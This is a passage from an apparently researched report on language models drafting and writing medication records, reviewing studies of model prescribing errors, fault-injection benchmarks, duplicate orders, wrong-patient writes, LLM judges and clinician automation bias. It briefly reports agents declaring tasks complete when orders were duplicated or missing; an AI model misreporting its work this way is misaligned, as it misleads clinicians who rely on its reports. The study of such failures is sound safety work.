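The oddest factual errors concerned Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, which is used for angina. The model misidentified it in three cases, once as containing clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker, and once as an opioid. It also treated Zapain, which combines codeine with paracetamol, as containing tramadol. Other errors concerned dose limits and formulations. The model flagged 30 mg of citalopram as too much for a 49-year-old man, although the maximum was 40 mg, and it treated anti-inflammatory gels as carrying the same risks as tablets.

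Overconfidence accounted for 51 failures. The model recommended that a 32-year-old woman stop taking the contraceptive pill at once. Her record mentioned a pregnancy five months earlier, but the model didn't check whether she was still pregnant. It also recommended that a 76-year-old woman with heart failure stop taking verapamil immediately. Verapamil can be dangerous in heart failure, but it was controlling her heart rate in atrial fibrillation, so somebody needed to find out why she was taking it and arrange an alternative. This was the only failure that a clinician rated as potentially severe.

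In 49 failures, the model applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient. In one case, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The model treated all four as omissions and recommended restarting them. The clinician thought stopping them was appropriate for someone near the end of life. A reconciliation tool could make a similar mistake with any drug that a doctor stopped on purpose, because a coded record often shows that a prescription ended but not why.

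Another 30 failures came from mistakes about how British prescribing works. One woman had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg. The model labelled the smaller one a duplicate and recommended stopping it, but she needed both to reach 3.75 mg, a dose that no single tablet provides. For a pregnant woman with two venlafaxine prescriptions, the model added the doses to get 525 mg a day, although one prescription had replaced the other and the record noted that she wasn't taking both. The two lisinopril entries in the simulated record described earlier raise the same question of whether one prescription adds to the other or replaces it.

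In the remaining 23 cases, the aim of the model's recommendation was sensible but the method was unsafe. It recommended that a 76-year-old woman stop amitriptyline immediately, when she needed to reduce it over several weeks. It recommended that a 27-year-old stop her contraceptive pill and then discuss alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in between.

A clinician also estimated the harm that would result if someone followed the model's advice without further review. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3 percent of failures, mild harm from 43.5 percent and moderate harm from 7.5 percent. Only the verapamil case was rated more severe. Normand and colleagues caution that changes to long-term medicines may be less likely to cause catastrophic harm than emergency prescribing. Their harm figures don't transfer to hospital admission, where a mistaken medication list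 can lead to a wrong dose the same evening.

### What a drug lookup can repair

Ordinary software could prevent many of the factual errors. A lookup in the NHS drug dictionary would give the ingredients of Monomil XL, much as the rule-based checks in a write path would verify a drug code. In reconciliation, a tool that misreads a brand name could report a duplicate that doesn't exist or put the wrong ingredient on the list. But even if lookups corrected all 25 factual errors, 153 of the 178 failures would remain.

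Three of those remaining failures are really failures of reconciliation:

- An 84-year-old woman had an active prescription for simvastatin. A note on another prescription told her to stop it while she took an antibiotic, but the model assumed that she was still taking it.
- A 95-year-old man had active prescriptions for ramipril and quinapril, two drugs of the same class. A note explained that ramipril was a substitute during a shortage of quinapril, so he was never taking both.
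- A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her record. The model recommended starting it urgently, although she must already have been using it, probably from a hospital clinic.

A more careful model could have avoided the first two errors, because the answer was in the prescription notes. The insulin was missing from the record. A model could infer from the diagnosis that she was taking some, but only the patient or her clinic could supply the product and dose. The clinic-prescribed apixaban in the constructed case presents the same difficulty, but it is much easier to overlook because no diagnosis proves that a patient is taking it.

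Better instructions may not be enough either. The model had already been told in the prompt that doctors often use several prescriptions to reach one dose, and that it should consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, but it still made both mistakes.

Other parts of the prompt probably encouraged overconfidence. They required specific actions such as "Stop diltiazem" and did not count a referral to a specialist alone as an intervention. Normand and colleagues wrote the prompt this way so that the answers would not all be passive, and they acknowledge that it may have contributed to overconfident answers. A reconciliation tool can instead let the model mark a line as unresolved. The model would still have to recognise when to use that option, and in tests by Cuturrufo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna often misjudged whether evidence was insufficient.

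The model also did worst on patients with the most medicines, who have the greatest need for an accurate list. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the clinician's grades, was 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Patients with more medicines were also older and had more diseases, and the researchers could not separate the effects of age, disease and number of medicines.

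The three other models tested were all smaller and scored lower on an automated version of the scale, including MedGemma, which has extra medical training. The secure environment could not run the largest models available in 2025, and models have improved considerably since. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about thresholds and read the prescription notes more reliably.

### Why one study looks like near success and the other like a warning

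| | MIRA's home medicines | Medication reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which drugs did the patient take before admission? | Which drugs are a problem, and what should happen? |
| Source of the right answer | The hospital's own list | One clinician's judgement |
| Unit of scoring | Each drug name | The whole patient |
| Could the model ask questions? | Yes, of a simulated patient | No |
| Result | 95.2% recall, 99.6% precision | Everything right in 46.9% of patients |

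Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted. MIRA's results look much worse when counted by patient. The 56 patients in its prescription check had an average of about eight prescriptions each, so if errors were independent, between 24 and 54 percent of patients would have had at least one prescription with a wrong field. If Normand and colleagues had reported only whether the model flagged the right patients, their main result would have been 95.7 percent accuracy.

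MIRA's paper also reports that MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8 percent of 311 shared cases, compared with 78.1 percent for board-certified physicians who used the same simulated patients and tools. This diagnostic accuracy is impressive, but it doesn't make the medication history any more complete.

The rest of the contrast reflects a real difference between getting drug names right and being clinically correct. If the reference list for the 95-year-old with ramipril and quinapril were his active prescriptions, a program that copied both names would have perfect recall and precision. But a doctor who ordered from that list could give him two ACE inhibitors together, a combination he had never taken and that could damage his kidneys. MIRA's scores measure this kind of copying, while the medication reviews required the model to notice that one of the drugs was only a stand-in, a kind of judgement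 at which it often failed.

Neither study tests reconciliation the way a pharmacist does it, which is to build a medication history from conflicting sources and resolve the differences. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues found one earlier system that did part of this. It extracted medicines from clinical notes, compared them with discharge prescriptions, and labelled each one "matched" or "discrepant", but did not try to determine which source was right. Their search ended in June 2024, so it would have missed any later study that compared a language model with a pharmacist.

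A study that involved no language model shows the need for that comparison. *Assessing accuracy of an electronic provincial medication repository* compared pharmacists' medication histories with the profiles in PharmaNet, the prescription database of British Columbia. The profile had at least one discrepancy for 84 percent of the patients. Staff had considered these patients in need of a full history, so they were probably harder cases than average.

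## Fault-injection tests of agents that write to a record

The tests on real patients' records scored which medicines a model listed or questioned while the record system worked properly. But hospital systems sometimes fail, including halfway through a change to a patient's record. Researchers use fault injection to study how agents respond to such failures. They break a tool on purpose in a known way and check what the agent does next.

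### A write that gets no answer

Suppose an agent with write access orders apixaban for the 78-year-old woman, and the connection times out before the server answers. The agent gets the same timeout message whether the order never reached the server or the server stored it and only the reply was lost. In the first case, she goes without an anticoagulant if the agent gives up. In the second, sending the order again creates a duplicate, and a nurse who gives both doubles her dose.

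Searching the record for the order before sending it again often prevents a duplicate, but it fails if the server is still processing the first request. The search then finds nothing, the agent sends a second order, and the first one appears a minute later.

### A benchmark that never stores the orders

Much of the evidence on clinical agents that write to a record comes from *MedAgentBench* (2025), a simulated hospital record system with 300 tasks written by clinicians and the records of 100 de-identified patients. In each of up to eight rounds, the agent can search the record, send a write or finish. Five of the ten kinds of task can involve a write. In one, the agent looks up a laboratory value and orders a replacement if the value is low. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, counted only three tasks that need a medication order, and none of the tasks is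 reconciliation.

The benchmark also never carries out a write. Restarting its server takes about 90 seconds, so the software only checks that the agent's request is readable data and then reports success. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this after 1,000 runs. The agents had sent 189 service requests, a type that includes referrals, and the server held none of them.

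The automatic "success" also hides errors that a real server would report. Bellibatlu's team sent the same service request to two addresses on the benchmark's own server. The server created the request at one address and rejected it at the other, but an agent in the benchmark would have received a success response for both. A test like this can score how well an agent words an order, but it can't detect a duplicate or lost write.

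### Six ways to break a tool

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks but carried out the writes and checked the record afterwards. Its benchmark, MedToolFault, has six classes of fault and 255 test tasks, 60 of which require a write.

| Fault | What happens | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects a search term, though its documentation lists one that works | 152 |
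| Transient failure | The server returns an error that disappears on a later attempt | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The search returns an outdated result | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | The search returns other patients' results | 104 |
| Provenance conflict | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | The write times out, in half the trials after it has succeeded | 120 |

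Zhan's team ran these 806 trials on eight open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters each. The team tested Qwen3-8B both with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers, so there were nine configurations in total.

A trial counts as a safe success if the agent gives the right answer, makes every required change and makes no forbidden one. If A, S and U are each 1 or 0 for a correct answer, the required changes and any forbidden change, then

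safe success = A × S × (1 − U)

A trial counts as an unsafe state (U = 1) if the agent makes a forbidden change, such as writing to the wrong patient's record, creating a duplicate, entering the wrong content or taking an unnecessary action. Omitting a required order fails the trial (S = 0) but doesn't count as an unsafe state, so an agent that never wrote anything would have no unsafe states. The unsafe-state measure is therefore a poor guide on its own to reconciliation, where omissions are the most common error.

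Depending on the model, each configuration failed 32.2 to 67.8 percent of the fault trials on tasks it had solved without faults. The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so these rates do not predict how often agents would fail in a hospital. They do show that an agent's success on a working system is weak evidence that it can handle faults.

### What MedGuard does

MedGuard is ordinary code that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent searches for test results, the code fetches the authoritative version, follows results that run over several pages, and removes entries for the wrong patient or test. For a write, it works in four steps:

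1. It searches the record for entries equivalent to the new one.
2. It sends the write.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, it repeats the search and compares the two sets of entries.
4. If exactly one new equivalent entry has appeared, it treats the write as done. If none has, it sends the write once more. If there are several, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

These are the results for seven of the nine configurations. The last column covers only tasks that the unguarded agent solved without faults and weights them equally.

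| Configuration | Safe success, no faults | With faults | With faults and MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 points |
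| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 points |

MedGuard raised safe success on solvable tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 points across all nine configurations. The gains for the weakest models are less impressive than they look. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's 20-point gain was measured on only the 34 tasks it solved without faults, and it still failed more than 86 percent of all its fault trials with MedGuard.

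The clearest result was for duplicate orders. In the 60 trials where the write had succeeded before the timeout, Qwen3-8B with thinking created five duplicates on its own and 51 under ordinary retry, a policy that treats a missing reply as a failed write. With MedGuard, no configuration created any. Llama and Phi also created none without MedGuard, but this isn't evidence of safe behavior, because they performed poorly overall and an agent that fails to place an order can't duplicate it.

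The retry policy did far worse than leaving the decision to the model because it followed the wrong rule every time, so fixed behaviour can be predictable and still unsafe.

Zhan's team tested whether better instructions would be enough by giving some agents a checklist for verifying the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each write. On fault trials, the checklist raised safe success from 49.0 to 59.9 percent for Ministral but did not improve it for Qwen3.5 (53.8 percent without the checklist, 51.2 with it) or for GPT-OSS-20B, a model added for the follow-up tests (70.0 and 69.4). With MedGuard, the three models reached 79.4, 71.8 and 92.2 percent, respectively. For Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

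When every agent was limited to 12 tool calls, including MedGuard's, the gains over unguarded agents were still between 14 and 21 points for the same three models, so extra calls alone do not explain the benefit.

MedGuard's advantage over the checklist instructions did not carry over to 100 read-only questions from FHIR-AgentBench. GPT-OSS-20B answered 133 of 500 fault trials correctly on its own, 175 with the checklist and 187 with MedGuard. The last two figures are too close to establish a difference, and even with MedGuard the model answered only 37 percent of the trials correctly.

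### Where MedGuard failed or made things worse

In the 202 fault trials that required an action, MedGuard reduced unsafe states for some models and increased them for others.

| Configuration | Unsafe states, unguarded | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 22 | 71 |

Unsafe states also increased for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with thinking, which had the highest rate of safe success. This is probably because MedGuard checks whether a write reached the record but not whether the patient needs it. If a weak model chooses the wrong order, code that helps more of its requests reach the record will also help that order reach it.

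Ministral showed the same pattern on a further set of tasks with altered clinical conditions. Its safe success rose by 22.9 points, but in the 504 trials that required an action, unsafe states rose from 172 to 307. The overall improvement didn't come from better execution of the required actions, and a hospital that looked only at the overall score would have missed the deterioration.

Qwen3.5 had the opposite problem on tasks that required it to act on records from another source. Its unsafe states fell from 12 to 0 of 435, but its safe successes also fell, from 481 to 297 of 732. Even when no fault was injected, its successes fell from 125 to 69 of 138.

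Zhan's team traced this to error messages. When the agent sent an invalid search, MedGuard replaced the server's explanation of the error with a general notice that verification had failed, so the agent repeated the search and never made the required write. The team did not test a version that passed on the original message. On the same tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's successes rose from 519 to 726 and its unsafe states fell from 62 to zero, so the failure came from the combination of this code and this model.

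MedGuard's write check also assumes that a stored entry is visible at once and that nobody else is writing. When the researchers hid a successful write from the next search, all four models tested scored 0 of 60, because MedGuard sends the write again whenever the search finds no new entry. When another program wrote an equivalent entry at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 3 successes in 120 trials to 60, but still failed half. Both conditions could plausibly occur on a hospital ward, where doctors, pharmacists and several programs may all change one record within minutes.

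### Why searching again is not always enough

A more capable model would make fewer of these mistakes, but some duplicates don't depend on the model. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 tests on nine recent models in a simulated workplace with services such as billing and email. Every task required each action to happen exactly once.

Frontier models created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of tests where a search could reveal whether a timed-out write had succeeded, compared with 18 percent for weaker models. The same frontier models created duplicates in 56 percent of tests where the first request was still being processed, and in 74 percent where the network delivered a single request twice.

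Li also proves that no amount of searching can solve the delayed case. Suppose a write times out at time t₀, and the server either never carries it out or carries it out after a delay δ. Let λ be the time before a stored write shows up in searches. An agent that always completes its task within a time T in the first case has to resend the write by t₀ + T. If δ is greater than T + λ, every search up to that moment gives the same result in both cases, so the agent also resends the write in the second case. The server later carries out the original as well, which leaves two copies in the record.

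An agent can avoid this by waiting out the longest possible delay, but few services document how long that is. It can also leave the outcome unresolved and ask a person.

The more general solution is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a write so that the server performs it only once, even if the request arrives several times. When Li made keys available for every write, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. A deterministic write path avoids both errors because its code gives each confirmed line one permanent identifier. The server must still perform the write only once when two copies arrive at the same moment, and a hospital should test that before relying on it.

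Again, software that simply retried failed requests in the background did harm, reducing the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. The agents' reports did not help find the duplicates, since in 90 percent of the tests with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Writing to the wrong patient's record

MedToolFault's patient-mismatch trials follow up a study by Klang and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues cite that study for its finding that agents write to records even when patient identities are inconsistent. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, apparently an earlier version of the study, describes the experiment. Agents received batches of ten emergency visits by one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes into the patient's record. They could enter "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure.

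The researchers then altered one visit in each batch. They replaced its whole header with another patient's, changed one digit of the record number, or changed the age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in all.

GPT-4.1 entered "UNKNOWN" for 17.4 percent of the swapped headers and never flagged the smaller changes. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4 percent of the swaps and fewer than 1 percent of the changed record numbers or ages. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it omitted a response in 12.6 percent of cases. These models are no longer current. Their task was to copy codes, with no specific instruction to compare identities, so the results measure unprompted detection. A pharmacist using a drafting tool would probably still expect it to detect a mismatch.

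*Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review that discusses the Klang study, recommends deterministic checks on patient identifiers before an agent acts. Ordinary code can compare two record numbers without error, but the comparison won't detect a mistake if the agent finds the wrong patient and then works consistently in her record, because all the numbers will match.

How a search presents its results can cause that error. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a retail test in which one search matched two customers. When the search returned only the wrong customer, or listed that customer first, many agents changed the wrong account. Showing every match reduced these errors. A medication tool could go further and start from the record the clinician already has open, so the agent never searches for a patient by name.

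### Orders that change from run to run

In the other study that Zhan's team cites, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether an agent acts the same way each time it gets identical input. They took 50 *MedAgentBench* tasks that can involve a write and ran each five times. They used two small models, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, at a temperature close to zero (0.05) and at 0.7, which allows more random variation.

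| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in any run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied between runs on every task where it placed one. Some of the differences were technical, such as sending the request to an address that would reject it, but in 28 tasks the clinical content changed, including the drug in five and the dose in three. In 26 tasks the order was missing from some runs, 72 in total, and in 61 of those runs the agent declared that it had finished.

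The benchmark's score often hid differences between runs. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed, but in different ways. The study found no task that an agent passed five times while changing the substance of its order, so the inconsistency it shows is limited to failures. Stronger models with better tools might do much better. GPT-4.1 reached a 91 percent success rate on a later version of the benchmark, in which agents no longer have to write their requests by hand.

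Lowering the temperature reduced the variation considerably, but even a temperature of zero did not guarantee identical output when the computer was handling other requests at the same time, as a hospital's server would. Bellibatlu's team tested 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt, repeating each 20 times. Under these shared conditions, four combinations produced more than one version of the text, although those four had each produced only one when the model handled requests one at a time. The prompts were short clinical questions, so the changes were in wording and not in orders.

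One good draft of a medication list is weak evidence that the next draft from the same record will be good. A hospital testing a tool that drafts these lists should run each record several times and compare the lists line by line, because the average score could stay the same while the tool omits different medicines each time.

### Errors that code catches and errors that a second model catches

Some developers use a second language model to check the first. To compare this with a program of fixed rules, Ghafouri copied correct runs from *MedAgentBench* and inserted one error into each copy. The program and six open-weight models acting as judges then checked the 416 faulty copies. The results for six of the eight kinds of error are below.

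| Inserted error | Copies | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 0% | 100% |

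Across all eight kinds of fault, the rules caught 71 percent, a majority of the judges caught 87 percent, and the two together caught 97 percent. The rules missed every wrong code because none of them covered codes. In a deterministic write path, a program could find a wrong code by comparing the order with the line the clinician confirmed, but Ghafouri's program had no confirmed line.

When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, without the record, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning to the full evidence did not improve their overall performance and made them worse at noticing values that contradicted the record. A model that checks a drafted medication list should therefore get the source entries, not the drafting model's explanation of its choices.

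Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, was the only judge to miss any of the tenfold overdoses, missing four of nine. If one action in 100 were faulty, three quarters of even the best judge's warnings would be false alarms.

Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules, so the rules probably did better than they would against errors from real use. The medication cases are also the least natural part of the test. The original benchmark had so few medication orders that a script, not an agent, produced 32 of the 34 correct runs used as starting points for these cases.

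### If the agent cannot write

In all these clinical tests, the agent decided what to write and no clinician confirmed it. With a deterministic write path, the agent no longer makes that decision, a clinician confirms what is written, and the writing program handles timeouts instead of the agent. The clinician could also reject some of the wrong orders that made unsafe states so common with Llama, although none of these experiments measured how many.

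A read-only agent would still meet most of the faults in MedToolFault. Of its 806 trials, 686 (85 percent) used faults such as failed searches, outdated results and results for the wrong patient, and only 120 involved an ambiguous write. Zhan and colleagues also tested MedGuard with parts removed. Across Qwen3.5, Ministral and GPT-OSS-20B, removing the checks on reads lowered safe success by 6.5 to 15.6 points, while removing the checks on writes lowered it by 4.8 to 7.4 points.

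Reconciliation would probably depend on the read checks even more, because it draws on several sources for every patient. If any search fails, the code should show the pharmacist which one failed and the server's original error message, and keep the list open until somebody has repeated the search or asked the patient.

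## Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

A deterministic write path records whatever the clinician confirms, including any errors the clinician overlooks. The number of errors that reach the record therefore depends on how many the model makes and how many the clinician detects:

errors left = errors proposed × (1 − share detected)

In a hypothetical example, a model drafts medication lists for 100 patients who take ten medicines each, and the lists contain 50 errors. If pharmacists catch 80 percent of the errors, 10 reach the record. If they catch 40 percent, 30 do.

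A better model doesn't always leave fewer errors, because people may check it less carefully. If a newer model made only 25 errors but the pharmacists' detection rate fell from 80 to 40 percent, 15 errors would reach the record instead of 10. The formula also leaves out errors that clinicians introduce while checking, such as changing a correct line.

### Why a missing medicine is harder to catch

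The pharmacist can check a wrong entry, such as daily methotrexate, against the prescription it cites. To find a missing medicine, the pharmacist has to search letters and pharmacy records or ask the patient, and can't be sure when the search is complete. A thorough search amounts to taking the whole history again.

Detection rates for the two kinds of error can therefore differ widely. Models in tests tend to omit more than they invent, so suppose 30 of the 50 errors are omissions and 20 are wrong entries. If pharmacists catch 80 percent of the wrong entries but only 30 percent of the omissions, 4 wrong entries and 21 omissions would reach the record. Omissions would make up 60 percent of the errors before the check and 84 percent afterwards.

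### Pharmacists with and without a model

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a model helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties, with a median of 13 medication orders, and included 91 errors adapted from reports at their hospital. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of seven or eight cases with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a different set without it. They reviewed the two sets in random order, at least a day apart, and had 90 minutes for each.

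An answer counted as correct only if it identified the order and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 91 errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| The 29 errors that could cause serious harm | About 44% | 52% | 66% |

The 44 percent follows from the researchers' statement that pharmacists with the model did 1.5 times as well on serious errors as pharmacists alone. Pharmacists with the model still failed to handle roughly 35 of the 91 errors correctly, including about ten of the 29 serious ones. The overall differences between the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the improvement could be due to chance.

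Together, the pharmacists and the model also found fewer errors than their separate scores might suggest. If they had missed errors independently and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion, they would have found about 74 percent (1 − 0.54 × 0.49). Either they tended to miss the same errors or the pharmacists rejected some correct suggestions.

The model seems to have made the pharmacists worse at handling one common kind of error, inappropriate dosing regimens. They correctly handled 52 percent of these on their own and 43 percent with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between institutions and that the model's training was not limited to current dosing guidelines. The result is worrying for reconciliation because a plausible wrong dose is already hard to spot.

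The study tested medication review, and in 33 of the 40 cases someone had already reconciled the medicines. The planted errors were also in the prescriptions, so the study does not measure how often pharmacists catch a model's own mistakes. In a more direct test, primary care physicians checked a model's draft replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. At that rate, 33 of the 50 errors in the assumed case would reach the record. Pharmacists checking medication lists might do better, since medicines are their speciality, but they might do worse on omissions.

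### Drafts that physicians checked in practice

Physicians have checked model drafts in two pilots with real patients, but neither tested medication lists. In the first, a tool called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries of hospital stays, and 11 physicians at a Stanford-run unit received the drafts by email each morning. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the tool produced 1,274 drafts over ten weeks in 2025, covering 384 discharges. Physicians used its text for 57 percent of the discharges.

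The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts, noting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented statements) in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Only 12 of the 100 were drafts they had chosen not to use, so the worst drafts may have been under-represented.

A summary can name the right drugs and still mislead. The worst-rated draft described in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't mention that the patient had finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have mistaken the oral antibiotics for a continuation of that course. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

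The physicians also overestimated how much time they saved. They estimated more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Nearly a third of the physicians estimated savings of more than 15 minutes, although the logs showed that a typical summary had taken only 10.7 minutes before the pilot. The researchers attribute the overestimates to revising a draft feeling like less effort than writing one. The reduced effort may have been a real benefit, since the physicians' burnout scores fell, but a hospital can't rely on staff impressions to find out whether a drafting tool saves time.

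The second pilot, at the University of California, Davis, used software that listens to clinic visits and drafts the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of them. They found that 18 percent had omissions, 11.5 percent had hallucinations, and 9.3 percent wrongly included or attributed real information from the visit. In 5.3 percent of the notes, at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected. The most serious errors included a wrong medication dose and an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

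In both pilots, the people who were supposed to catch the errors also counted them. The results therefore leave out any omission that no physician noticed, and each reported rate is the actual error rate multiplied by the share of errors detected. If the Stanford physicians recognised only half of the drafts with omissions, the true rate would be 50 percent, not the reported 25 percent.

The Davis physicians could also compare the note with what they remembered of the visit, usually from only a few hours earlier. A pharmacist who opens a drafted medication list before meeting the patient has no such memory to check it against.

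Edit rates for the drafts are hard to interpret. The Davis physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across physicians. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, point out that a low edit rate can mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. In the Davis ratings, 68 percent of notes had no reported problems, so leaving 15 percent unedited could be reasonable.

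### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead clinicians to miss both kinds of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users of automated systems overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. A pharmacist might overlook the missing apixaban, or confirm the outdated warfarin because the draft marks it "keep".

Physicians trained in AI can still miss the model's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial, first released as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult advice from GPT-4o. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was error-free. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the mean scores as 73.3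 and 84.9 percent, with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

Experienced clinicians are better at catching a model's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A medication tool that produces many correct lists in a row could build trust in the same way.

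Links to sources can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

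In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

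The danger is greater for a medication list because the draft may exactly match a genuine but outdated source, such as the old warfarin prescription. Source links help clinicians catch errors the model introduces, such as daily methotrexate, but are little help when the source is wrong.

The bias may be weaker in ordinary practice than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists who had used a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by those who had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is evidence that the specialists did not copy the model wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed particular mistakes.

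A hospital can test how well clinicians catch the model's errors before patients depend on those checks. It could plant wrong entries and omissions in practice drafts, ask pharmacists to review the drafts, and count how many of each type of error they catch.

### Three ways to confirm a list

The software could let a clinician confirm the whole list with one button, require a decision on each line, or hide the draft until the clinician has entered a history independently. No published experiment appears to have compared these methods for medication lists, but the studies above suggest how each would affect a clinician's chance of catching the errors in the constructed case.

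| Method | Methotrexate listed as daily | Apixaban missing | Work for the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button | Caught only if the clinician chooses to read the line | Nothing prompts a search | One click |
| Line by line | The clinician has to decide on the line and can open its source | Nothing prompts a search | One decision per medicine |
| Own history first | Appears as a difference if the clinician recorded the frequency | Appears as a difference if the patient or another source mentions it | An interview before seeing the draft |

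A single button that accepts every line at once is probably the worst choice. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort. With this button, a clinician can accept ten lines in one click but needs several clicks to change one of them. The log also can't show which lines the clinician considered.

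Deciding line by line narrows the gap in effort between accepting an entry and correcting it. But a pharmacist with 20 patients who take ten medicines each would face 200 decisions, nearly all of them "yes", and could start confirming by habit.

Clinicians' record with drug alerts suggests that they may miss the model's errors. Ong and colleagues report that physicians override as many as 95 percent of these alerts, and Zheng and colleagues cite 90 percent. Neither figure is a current measurement. The research on alert fatigue that Ong's team cites dates from 2016 to 2021 and describes conventional rule-based software.

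Prescribers can override most alerts without being careless. If only five of every 100 alerts matter, a perfect prescriber would override the other 95. But a prescriber who overrides 95 out of habit may override some of the five that matter. Requiring the same click on every line of a medication list could create the same habit.

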